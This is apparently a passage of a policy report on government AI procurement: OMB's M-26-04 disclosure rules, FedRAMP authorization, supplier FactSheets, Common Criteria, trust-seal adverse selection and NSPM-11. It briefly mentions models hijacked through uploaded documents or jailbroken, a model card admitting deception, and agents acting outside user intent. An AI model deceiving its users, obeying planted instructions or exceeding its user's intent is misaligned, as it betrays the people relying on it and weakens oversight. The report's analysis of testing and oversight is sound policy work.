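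| Red-teaming report | Which attacks the testers tried and which ones worked | Often nobody outside the supplier, though a buyer can try the same attacks |
| Training information | Whether the data resemble the buyer's own cases | Almost nobody, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Incident contact | Nothing before the purchase, but later complaints can reveal faults that tests missed | The supplier, which receives the complaints |

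Test results and red-teaming reports come closest to showing that a model is safe, but a reader has to know what the testers tried. A report that covered only publicly known attacks, for example, would have made GLM-5.2 look almost impossible to hijack.

### The two Unbiased AI Principles

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. OMB turned them into purchasing instructions that December in M-26-04:

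- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

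The order named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. OMB left the example out.

Agencies must request the four items described earlier whenever they buy a language model, but OMB requires little for each. It describes what model cards often contain but sets no minimum, and it accepts a general email inbox for complaints.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. OMB suggests 12 further items, in four groups:

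- **Training and set-up:** steps that affect factual accuracy, the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, red teaming for bias, any development abroad, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations.
- **Evaluations:** the supplier's bias tests and methods, and its scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.
- **Customer controls:** ways to add instructions or filters, tools for comparing outputs, and features that make the model cite its sources.
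- **Changes by intermediaries:** anything a reseller or integrator has added to the developer's model.

One of the bias tests OMB mentions uses pairs of prompts. A tester might ask a model for the best case for a tax cut and then the best case against it, and compare the length and tone of the answers and the number of refusals across hundreds of such pairs. OMB adds that some comparisons will need several languages, and CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese and English illustrate this need.

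How much an agency learns also depends on the seller. OMB accepts that a reseller may know little about the model and that the developer may not help, so two agencies could buy the same model through different companies and receive quite different evidence about it. OMB also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where possible.

### How much of this concerns safety

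Most of M-26-04 concerns accuracy and political neutrality. None of the 12 extra items covers how well a model resists hijacking or jailbreaks, or whether it leaks private data, and the item on red teaming is about bias. OMB also tells agencies to limit any extra requests to matters "directly relevant to the Principles", so an agency that wants evidence about security has to rely on other rules.

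Accuracy can itself be a safety matter, however. If the benefits agency's summariser leaves out the medical evidence that decides a case, a claimant may lose an income. Neutrality matters much less for that job. Similarly, OMB expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. OMB also lets agencies use the documents more widely when they compare bids, if they say so in the solicitation. An agency could therefore give credit for a frank account of a model's risks, but it does not have to.

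The Department of Energy asks for much more safety information in its May 2026 instructions for carrying out OMB's memorandum. Under its contract clause, suppliers must document known failure modes, including subjects on which the model is less reliable. On request, they must describe their red teaming and other adversarial tests, not only those for bias. A supplier that builds on another company's model must also explain, if asked, what it changed and how the changes are likely to affect risk, which would have been useful with Composer 2.

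The department also requires tests for accuracy, bias, security flaws and robustness before any system goes into use, though it does not specify who must run them. The supplier itself checks each year that the system still complies. The instructions do not yet apply to management and operating contracts, through which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that John Tenaglia, who is in charge of contracting policy, told the military services and defence agencies that compliance was mandatory. He attached three templates. The office that wants the AI uses the first to select which documents to require. The other two contain standard wording for the solicitation and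 for the contract.

Tenaglia let each part of the department adapt the wording to the context and risk of a purchase. The office that wants the product therefore strongly influences how much evidence the supplier must give. OMB also encourages but does not require agencies to apply its memorandum to national security systems. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal from the same month for new reporting requirements on the Pentagon's large AI contractors, but the proposal is not law.

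### The case for and against the memorandum

The order addresses a real problem. Google's Gemini once produced pictures of historical figures that were so diverse they were historically inaccurate. A critic of the order writing for Tech Policy Press concedes that this was a design failure, but argues that it came from a rush to market and that developers can fix such errors as they find them.

OMB's instructions are also milder than the order's title suggests. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that they resemble how the government usually treats high-risk contracts, and that the word "woke" appears only where OMB cites the order. M-26-04 does not ban any model by name, but it gives every agency a reason to request documents that some had never asked for, and gives suppliers a reason to respond. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White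 House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advised suppliers to read the new clauses carefully because of the risk of termination.

Some critics object to the government judging neutrality at all. R Street, a free-market think tank, warned that the order could be overreach and could undo some of the good in the administration's otherwise light-touch AI policy. The objection has some force, because an administration that can end a contract over bias has an incentive to find bias in answers it dislikes. Testing models with paired prompts and publishing the results would make that harder, but OMB doesn't require either step.

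*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that OMB demands too little. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, calls the memorandum a good starting point but objects that suppliers evaluate themselves and nobody has to verify the result. xAI's model cards for Grok show what can happen without a minimum standard. According to Hickok, xAI released Grok 4 without a card, then later published one that acknowledged deception and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what the company had done about them. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

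Contracts that predate the memorandum, including those with most of the big developers, are another gap. OMB wants agencies to add the new terms to them where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. xAI's 18-month agreement from September 2025 could run until March 2027 without the terms.

Hickok and other campaigners had also warned OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not acted and was expanding Grok's use. The public cannot tell whether the government's version does the same, but an administration that took the principles seriously would want to know.

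Hickok objects that complaints go to the supplier, which then decides whether to act, but OMB also told agencies to create a process for their own staff to report violations. A claimant who never sees the summariser can't use that process. Hickok also objects that M-26-04 does not mention independent evaluation, but agencies still have to test products under M-25-22, though many have few people able to do so.

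### What suppliers wrote on 39 FactSheets

State and local governments have been collecting this kind of document for longer. In 2023 some of them formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Suppliers must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of the completed sheets. The coalition mostly checks that a sheet is complete, not that it is accurate.

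For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 sheets earned the top score for describing intended use and its limits. Only seven earned the top score for describing training data, while 10 got the middle score and 22 the lowest. One supplier wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them. Many suppliers left the box for their responsible AI policies blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was in progress.

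Suppliers gave equally little detail about performance. Twenty-one reported no results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a score but did not describe the test behind it. None reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not repeat a test or use the scores to compare two products. Some suppliers answered with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

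One sheet listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the supplier asked 20 questions and the system got 18 right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If it got 1,800 out of 2,000 right, the range narrows to about 89% to 91%. A buyer who doesn't know the number of questions can't tell these cases apart. Even the larger test would mean little if its questions were easier than those residents ask.

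The interviews suggest why suppliers leave so much out. Suppliers expect anything they send to a government to become public under open-records laws, where competitors can read it. One called its methods "our edge". Many also build on another company's model and don't know what that company trained it on. And because the registry is searchable, suppliers use it to advertise their products. Some buyers don't mind the missing detail. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that it mattered whether the product solved the problem, not how it worked.

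Kuehnert and colleagues do not accuse suppliers of bad faith, and they warn that their scores involve judgment. The researchers had also volunteered in the coalition they were studying. The suppliers had chosen to take part, so others may well disclose even less. However, all nine supplier interviewees worked for firms with 200 people or fewer, so the results may not apply to large developers, which have the resources to write long model cards. The scale measures how much a supplier wrote, not whether it was true, so an invented test described in detail could have scored well.

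### Refusals and purchases that nobody reviews

In the seven-city study by Johnson and colleagues, suppliers often refused when staff asked for more information, usually citing intellectual property. They withheld accuracy figures for separate demographic groups, and some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled product, so they had to decide with little besides the supplier's account.

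Suppliers' answers did not always help buyers. A privacy specialist said her department asked for a statistical measure of performance but did not know what counted as a good value. In another city, staff bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier that it might make things up.

One city's policy required an AI review before any purchase, and the official in charge rejected a product when its supplier called basic performance information "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere could not reject products, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards. A request for documents can therefore be binding in some cities but not in others.

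Many products never reach a reviewer. Cities used free tools, bought cheap ones on a government purchasing card, accepted AI as donations, and acquired it through "piggyback" contracts, in which one government adopts terms that another has negotiated. Suppliers also added AI features to software that a city already had under contract, and some would not let the city switch them off. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI arrives by routes like these, which most proposals for reform do not address. They base their estimate of how much AI arrives this way on what 19 employees told them, not on a count of purchases, but a questionnaire attached to formal bids clearly misses many products.

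Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that did not depend on a product's price. These reviews worked best where staff had to request all software through one system, because reviewers could then see what their colleagues were trying to buy.

### Checklists need experts

Some governments give their buyers a checklist for judging suppliers' answers. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined two checklists, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, and talked to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They found few gaps in what the checklists covered, but found that using one properly takes an expert. If the buyer doesn't have an expert, a supplier may only need to give an answer that sounds plausible.

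Canada's directive, for example, requires tests for unintended bias in the data. Suppose a tool predicts whether people will reoffend, and it is wrong about 100 out of 1,000 people in each of two racial groups. In one group, 80 of those 100 people are wrongly labeled high risk, compared with 20 in the other. The supplier can truthfully report 90% accuracy for both groups. A purchasing officer might accept that as proof of fairness without checking, as a statistician would, how many errors of each type the tool made in each group.

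Zick and colleagues also had a Harvard research group look for ways to satisfy the World Economic Forum's guidelines on paper while defeating their purpose. The group mostly did this by reading requirements narrowly. A supplier could claim that its algorithm was too complex to explain, even though a simpler model might work just as well. Or it could report the age, sex and race of the patients in its training data but omit how many had weak immune systems, which could matter more for a tool that decides who gets a vaccine first. This was a brainstorming exercise, so it doesn't show how often suppliers use these tactics.

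The checklists had some of the same loopholes as the cities' reviews. One city used AI to analyse camera footage of parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood, and the project was cheap enough to avoid the full process. In Brazil, a government lawyer said public bodies built most of their AI themselves, so a checklist for purchases did not apply.

### Documents as the start of a conversation

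Weak documents can still be useful if the buyer follows them up. Kuehnert and colleagues found that buyers and suppliers both valued the FactSheet as a way to begin a working relationship. One supplier, for example, wrote that it managed bias through a "mandatory human review process". That is poor evidence of fairness, but the city can then ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A privacy specialist recalled a supplier that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer as a "gotcha", and the two then worked on improving the system.

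Conversations between buyers and suppliers can make a product safer to use. In the seven-city study, a drone supplier told the city where its technology performed badly, and the city changed its policy to keep the drones out of those settings. Penalising the supplier for every admitted weakness would have discouraged that answer. This is a good reason for buyers to keep asking for documents and to count a frank list of failures in the supplier's favour.

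But talking to the supplier works best when the buyer has an expert to ask the questions and the power to refuse the product. A city employee who signs up for a free chatbot has nobody to talk to. A reseller that knows nothing about how the model was trained can't explain it, even to a buyer it has a good relationship with.

An outside tester can choose the questions itself instead of leaving the choice to a supplier, who will naturally fill in a form with ones that suit it. CAISI's tests, for example, put DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind the best American models than DeepSeek's own figures did. Testers could also examine trade secrets in confidence and publish only their results, which would ease suppliers' fear of open-records laws. One good test could serve hundreds of cities that cannot run their own. Staff in the seven cities wanted something similar, third-party certification.

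Kuehnert and colleagues recommend supplementing the documents with independent audits, trial runs and system tests, and letting governments share their experiences of a product. They present the benefits as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that buyers who combine these checks choose safer systems. Zick and colleagues point out that people would first have to agree on what an AI audit includes and who is qualified to do one. They expect even good auditors to miss things, so they also want governments to publish as much as possible about training data and performance. But the suppliers said in interviews that the more a government publishes, the less they are willing to write down. Publishing the tester's findings in full and keeping the supplier's technical files confidential would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the supplier can't veto what the tester publishes.

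## Government approved lists and the tests behind them

Before a US agency uses a hosted AI service such as ChatGPT, an outside assessor has usually checked how securely the supplier runs it. The assessor looks at the computers, accounts and encryption around the model. Testing the model's answers is mostly up to the agency.

A supplier normally has to get through three gates before federal staff can use its service.

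| Gate | What officials look at | Who does the checking | Cost to the supplier | Does anyone test the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA schedule or OneGov agreement | The company, its prices and its acceptance of government terms | GSA contracting staff | Staff time and, on the schedule, a small fee on sales | No |
| FedRAMP authorization | The security of the cloud service | An assessor the supplier usually hires, then government reviewers | Tens of thousands of dollars to millions | Not as a rule |
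| The agency's own permission | The planned use, the data and the remaining risk | The agency's officials | Mostly time spent answering questions | Sometimes, and OMB requires it for high-impact uses |

### A place on a GSA contract

GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a set of standing contracts with thousands of suppliers. To join, a company submits financial records, evidence of past work and a price list. A contracting officer decides whether the company is likely to deliver and whether its prices are fair, and checks that it isn't barred from government work. The officer can do all of this without examining the product. Once the company is on the schedule, agencies can order from it without running a full competition.

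OneGov agreements are better known because of their prices. GSA negotiates one deal for the whole government, often directly with the developer, and in August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. A price that low removes a budget check that sometimes improves safety, though that isn't its purpose. An official who has to find $500,000 in a budget will probably ask what the product is for and whether it works, but has no budgetary reason to ask when it costs $1.

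### FedRAMP and the computers around the model

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011 because agencies kept repeating each other's security reviews of the same cloud services. A provider now documents its security once, an assessor tests it, and any agency can reuse the results. FedRAMP has three main levels (Low, Moderate and High), based on how much harm a breach would do. The traditional Moderate level has more than 300 security controls on matters such as who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, how quickly it repairs flaws and what it does after a break-in.

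For the benefits agency, a FedRAMP review could reveal that another customer might be able to read its appeal files, but it would not reveal that the model leaves out medical evidence. It also might not reveal that a claimant could hijack the model through an uploaded document, because the service is supposed to accept uploads. The traditional controls predate this kind of attack, though an assessor hired to break into the service might think to try it.

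The controls also apply in much the same way wherever the model comes from. An American cloud company could meet them while hosting Chinese weights, although an agency's origin rules might still bar the model.

The traditional route is slow and expensive. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, collected cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Most providers also needed an agency to sponsor them, and a sponsor is hard to find for a company with no government customers.

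GSA announced a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It replaces much of the written documentation with "Key Security Indicators", which are specific security outcomes that a provider demonstrates, where possible, through continuous automated checks. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) states that AI providers no longer need a sponsor to enter the process. OpenAI (2026), which received a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API in April 2026, wrote that it had not had to choose "between speed and rigor". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view, but it has some merit. An automated check from this morning is better evidence about a server than a document from last year, though neither is evidence about the model's answers.

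AI services can also move to the front of the queue. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria that August, and a service must meet all of them:

- features that large organisations need, such as single sign-on and different permissions for different staff
- a guarantee that information a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
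- a place on the GSA schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The data guarantee is the closest of the five criteria to a safety requirement, but none of them concerns what the model does. The demand criterion favours products that are already popular, so a small developer with a safer model but no federal customers would need the council's recommendation.

The faster process has not always met its planned dates. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected to complete the first three AI authorizations in January. The pilot of the next phase, which FedRAMP described as a "massive set of complex changes", was due to run until the end of March.

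GSA officials have accurately described this as a security review. When the priority scheme began, MeriTalk quoted a senior official, Shedd, as saying agencies would get technologies "vetted using FedRAMP's security standards". But a busy manager who sees an AI product marked "authorized" can easily assume the authorization also covers the model.

### The agency's own permission

A FedRAMP authorization does not require any agency to use a product. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that use depends on "each agency's policies and authorization decisions". A senior official at the agency must sign to accept the remaining risk.

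According to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025), a 2022 law directs agencies to lean towards accepting products that FedRAMP has already authorized, so that they repeat as little work as possible. Agencies can still add security requirements. Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wanted agencies to reuse authorizations more and told them, "We need to trust one another."

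That advice is sound for encryption, which works the same way for every customer, but not for the model's behaviour, which depends on the job. If the Department of Agriculture is happy with a model that drafts its emails, the benefits agency has learned almost nothing about how the model summarises medical records.

This last gate is the only one where federal rules clearly call for tests of behaviour. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, requires them to test high-impact AI before deployment and to write an assessment of its likely effects. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances. For lower-risk uses, M-25-22 requires testing only "to the greatest extent practicable". The agency is therefore responsible for the check that matters most for a claimant, though it may have the fewest people able to do it.

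GSA has tried to help with USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several developers. It is unrelated to the Maryland firm called (US)AI. GSA said staff could use the platform and its evaluation tools to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". According to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026), 15 agencies were using it as a pilot, many more were waiting, and GSA planned to start charging for it in fiscal year 2027. A trial on real work would be more useful to most buyers than any supplier's document. But staff who try a chatbot for an afternoon mainly learn whether they like it, and charging agencies could deter the small ones that most need the platform.

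### Common Criteria and who decides what to test

Governments have certified technology for decades, and the older schemes show how a certificate can be accurate and still mislead a buyer.

Common Criteria is an international standard, dating from the 1990s, for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The supplier first writes a "security target" that defines which parts of the product the evaluation covers, which threats the product should resist and what environment it will run in. A licensed laboratory, which the supplier pays, checks the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Certificates traditionally carried a level from 1 to 7. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the supplier's claims, so a product can earn a high level for modest claims.

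The usual example is Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system, which received a level 4 certificate in 2002, a high level for ordinary commercial software. The standard requirements used in the evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and that threats were inadvertent or casual. Many computers running Windows 2000 were on the open internet, where neither assumption held, and worms continued to infect them.

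An AI supplier could do the same thing by choosing what to test. It could truthfully certify that a model without access to tools resists every publicly known hijacking attack in English. An agency that connected the model to its email would be using it in conditions the test didn't cover.

From about 2009, the American authority moved to "protection profiles", which are common requirements for a type of product that government and industry experts write together. A firewall company can no longer leave an awkward threat out of its requirements, and buyers can compare certificates. National-security agencies generally have to buy products evaluated against a profile, where a suitable one exists. But writing and maintaining a profile for each type of product is slow, even for firewalls.

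### Edelman's study of certified websites

The Windows certificate was at least accurate within its stated scope. A certificate can also be worse than no information if mainly untrustworthy suppliers seek it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied two privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He took roughly half a million of the most popular sites and compared those with a seal to those without, using the results of automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company that checked whether sites sent junk mail, spread spyware or linked to scams.

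| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The true rate for sites with the seal could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 7%, which is still well above 2.5%.

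The explanation is a selection effect. A famous shop gains little from a seal, because customers trust it already, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier turns few applicants away, the dubious sites apply and get in. Edelman puts the condition for a useful seal in one line. Writing *s* for having a seal and *t* for being trustworthy, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

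P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*)

Trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. His figures show the opposite for TRUSTe. About 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones.

TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It relied mainly on sites' assessments of their own practices, and it reported revoking two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

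The seal also seems to have got worse over time. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He judged the earlier sites by how they behaved later, so this trend is less certain than the main result.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, TRUSTe could still have admitted too many bad sites. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules were about disclosing privacy practices, and a site could follow them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

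Complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test, and their owners may be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's sites still did worse. Three bad sites are too few to show that BBBOnLine's seal was better than none, and its apparent advantage did not hold among the complicated sites.

Edelman credits BBBOnLine's better results to its detailed review of each applicant. But that review also caused the privacy programme to fail. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

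FedRAMP is less exposed to this kind of selection than TRUSTe was. Agencies generally need an authorization for any cloud service, so good and bad suppliers both have to apply, and the review is demanding. A voluntary "safe AI" seal would be much closer to TRUSTe, especially if suppliers paid for it and filled in their own answers. As with BBBOnLine, FedRAMP's careful review creates a queue, which leads to pressure to review less. Agencies also face the problem behind Edelman's reply to TRUSTe, that people read more into a mark than the certifier checked.

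### CAISI's role in federal purchasing

CAISI has tested models more thoroughly than most agencies could, as its evaluations of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai show. Agencies do not have to use its results when they buy, and suppliers do not need a pass from CAISI to sell to the government.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced the closest link so far, an agreement between CAISI and GSA to support USAi. GSA described the aim as clearer and more consistent ways to test AI before agencies use it in real settings. According to Executive Gov, CAISI will supply guidelines for assessing a system before deployment, methods for evaluating how staff use it, and tools for measuring its performance after deployment.

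A memorandum of understanding is a promise between two agencies and does not bind suppliers. The planned products are methods rather than assessments of particular models. Still, good methods would address the shortage that Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found, because an agency with two technical staff could run a ready-made test that it could not have designed.

In July 2026, NIST unveiled a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will grade models in selected areas on data unavailable elsewhere. As with CAISI's private programming test, developers cannot train on the questions in advance.

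In October 2026, the NSA issued joint guidance with a NIST body called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name (NSA, 2026). The guidance, which is also advice rather than a condition of sale, recommends ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its user's intent during testing.

### The June 2026 framework for early access

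The government's most ambitious testing programme has little to do with purchasing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It set up a process with these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
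3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order states that it creates no licence or permit for releasing a model, and it sets no condition for selling to the government. The benchmark also doesn't measure what most buyers need to know. A high score means that a model could be dangerous in an attacker's hands, not that it is unreliable, so the score would not help the benefits agency judge the model's summaries. A high score may even make a model easier for some buyers to get, because the order tells officials to help agencies, local governments, rural hospitals and community banks get covered models for their own defence.

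The public knows little about how the process works. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) stated in mid-October that even the models it covers were unknown. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

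Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, cites two events from that summer. The export directive that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models came ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group at the government's request, then launched it widely after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress is a think tank that opposes the administration on many other issues, but this sequence is hard to explain if developers felt free to refuse.

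This power affects buyers indirectly, because an agency cannot buy a model that the government has stopped a company from releasing, whatever the agency's own tests found. But release and purchase are separate decisions, and permission to release a model does not show that it suits a particular job.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and publishing criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff. They do not depend on money from AI developers, whereas TRUSTe and the Common Criteria laboratories were weakened by depending on money from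 the companies they assessed. But the centres do depend on money from the defence agencies, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

### Standards for national-security buyers

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) for the military and intelligence agencies. It goes further than any other federal document on buying AI towards making a model's behaviour a condition of purchase.

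The memorandum requires these agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one continues to perform when conditions change, including under conditions it was not intended for. A system is steerable if its internal behaviour can be shaped towards chosen objectives, and controllable if it can be monitored and corrected. The agencies must also test and evaluate systems, and ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

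The memorandum left most of the detail for later. By 3 September, officials had to issue a policy on governing AI in national-security systems. By 3 October, they had to update their purchasing processes, draft basic security practices and submit standard methods for testing. The memorandum allows officials to classify the test methods and requires publication only "where appropriate", so suppliers without clearances may never see the standard they must meet.

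Like other federal purchasing rules, the memorandum binds suppliers only through their contracts, and Crowell & Moring expects those contracts to include the memorandum's requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year.

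The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the standard precise, but adds that it is "only as good as the means to verify it". "Precise" seems generous, because the memorandum doesn't specify how often a model may fail and still count as reliable. A laboratory can check whether a firewall blocks a particular kind of traffic, but to check a model's reliability it needs a permitted failure rate, which has to come from the test methods.

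The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but it also directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". In May 2026, a month before the memorandum called for standard tests, the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks.

The NSA will have a large part in what follows. It helps to write the security practices and test methods, and *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a further policy in June made the NSA's director the national manager for national-security systems. The same policy re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which must now help write the AI governance policy. The committee's rules made Common Criteria evaluation a requirement for national-security buyers, so it has experience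 of both the supplier-written security target and the protection profile. The protection profile would be the better model for AI.

### California's executive order

In March 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state officials to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state (Executive Order N-5-26). Suppliers would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

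The order covers harms that FedRAMP doesn't. But it binds state departments, not companies, so suppliers must provide a certification only when the state requires it in its solicitations and contracts. The certification is also the supplier's own statement, like the answers on the FactSheets, where many suppliers left the box for their responsible AI policies blank. A supplier that must sign a certification to win a contract probably won't leave it blank, and a false certification could have legal consequences. The certification would be stronger evidence if the state tested some of the products afterwards.

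### China's lists and its registration of AI services

China has one system for deciding which technology the state buys and another for deciding which AI services the public can use.

Since December 2023, a Chinese state evaluation centre has published lists of processors, operating systems and databases that it rates "secure and reliable". Under purchasing guidelines, government offices are to require that rating. The first lists contained only Chinese products. Evaluators reportedly ask for design documents and source code, but they also weigh how much of the design and production takes place in China. Because the rating combines technical review with origin, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing foreign product failed the review or was never eligible. In late 2025 the authorities reportedly added domestic AI chips, including Huawei's, to an official purchasing list.

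China's registration system does test how models behave. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency had registered 346 services by March 2025. The accompanying technical standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

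No American approval process sets a pass mark of this kind for a chatbot. But the first risks on the Chinese list are political, such as content that undermines the state or its socialist values, so a pass is partly evidence of successful censorship and only weak evidence about security. DeepSeek operates under these rules, and CAISI still found its models easy to jailbreak and hijack. Both results can be true because registration covers a service with its filters in place, while CAISI tested the model weights alone against deliberate attacks.

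The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, cites China's veto over AI products as a warning. It argues that a government that vets models before release can extract concessions from companies that need its approval to earn money. That objection is much weaker against a test for government purchases, because a company that fails can still sell to everyone else, provided that the government publishes what it tests and does not also control release.

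### When an approved model changes

Approvals last for years, and developers replace their models every few months. The schemes deal with this in different ways.

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. After a minor change, the supplier can keep the certificate by submitting an analysis of the change's effects, but a major change requires a new evaluation. As a result, a buyer may have to choose between a certified version with known flaws and a repaired version that nobody has certified.

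FedRAMP authorizes a service, not a particular model. OpenAI's authorization covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API, which included GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The company plans to keep adding features through FedRAMP's "Significant Change Notification" process. Providers used to need approval before a significant change, but under the newer process they mostly notify their customers, in advance if the change is large. The process covers the service's security. If a provider replaced a model with one that was equally well protected but omitted more medical evidence, the omissions would not require a new authorization.

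China's standard calls for companies to repeat the security assessment after an important update, but they can do this themselves. NSPM-11 is the strictest on paper because it requires government approval for any material change to a system that a mission depends on. This prevents unannounced changes but could also delay urgent repairs.

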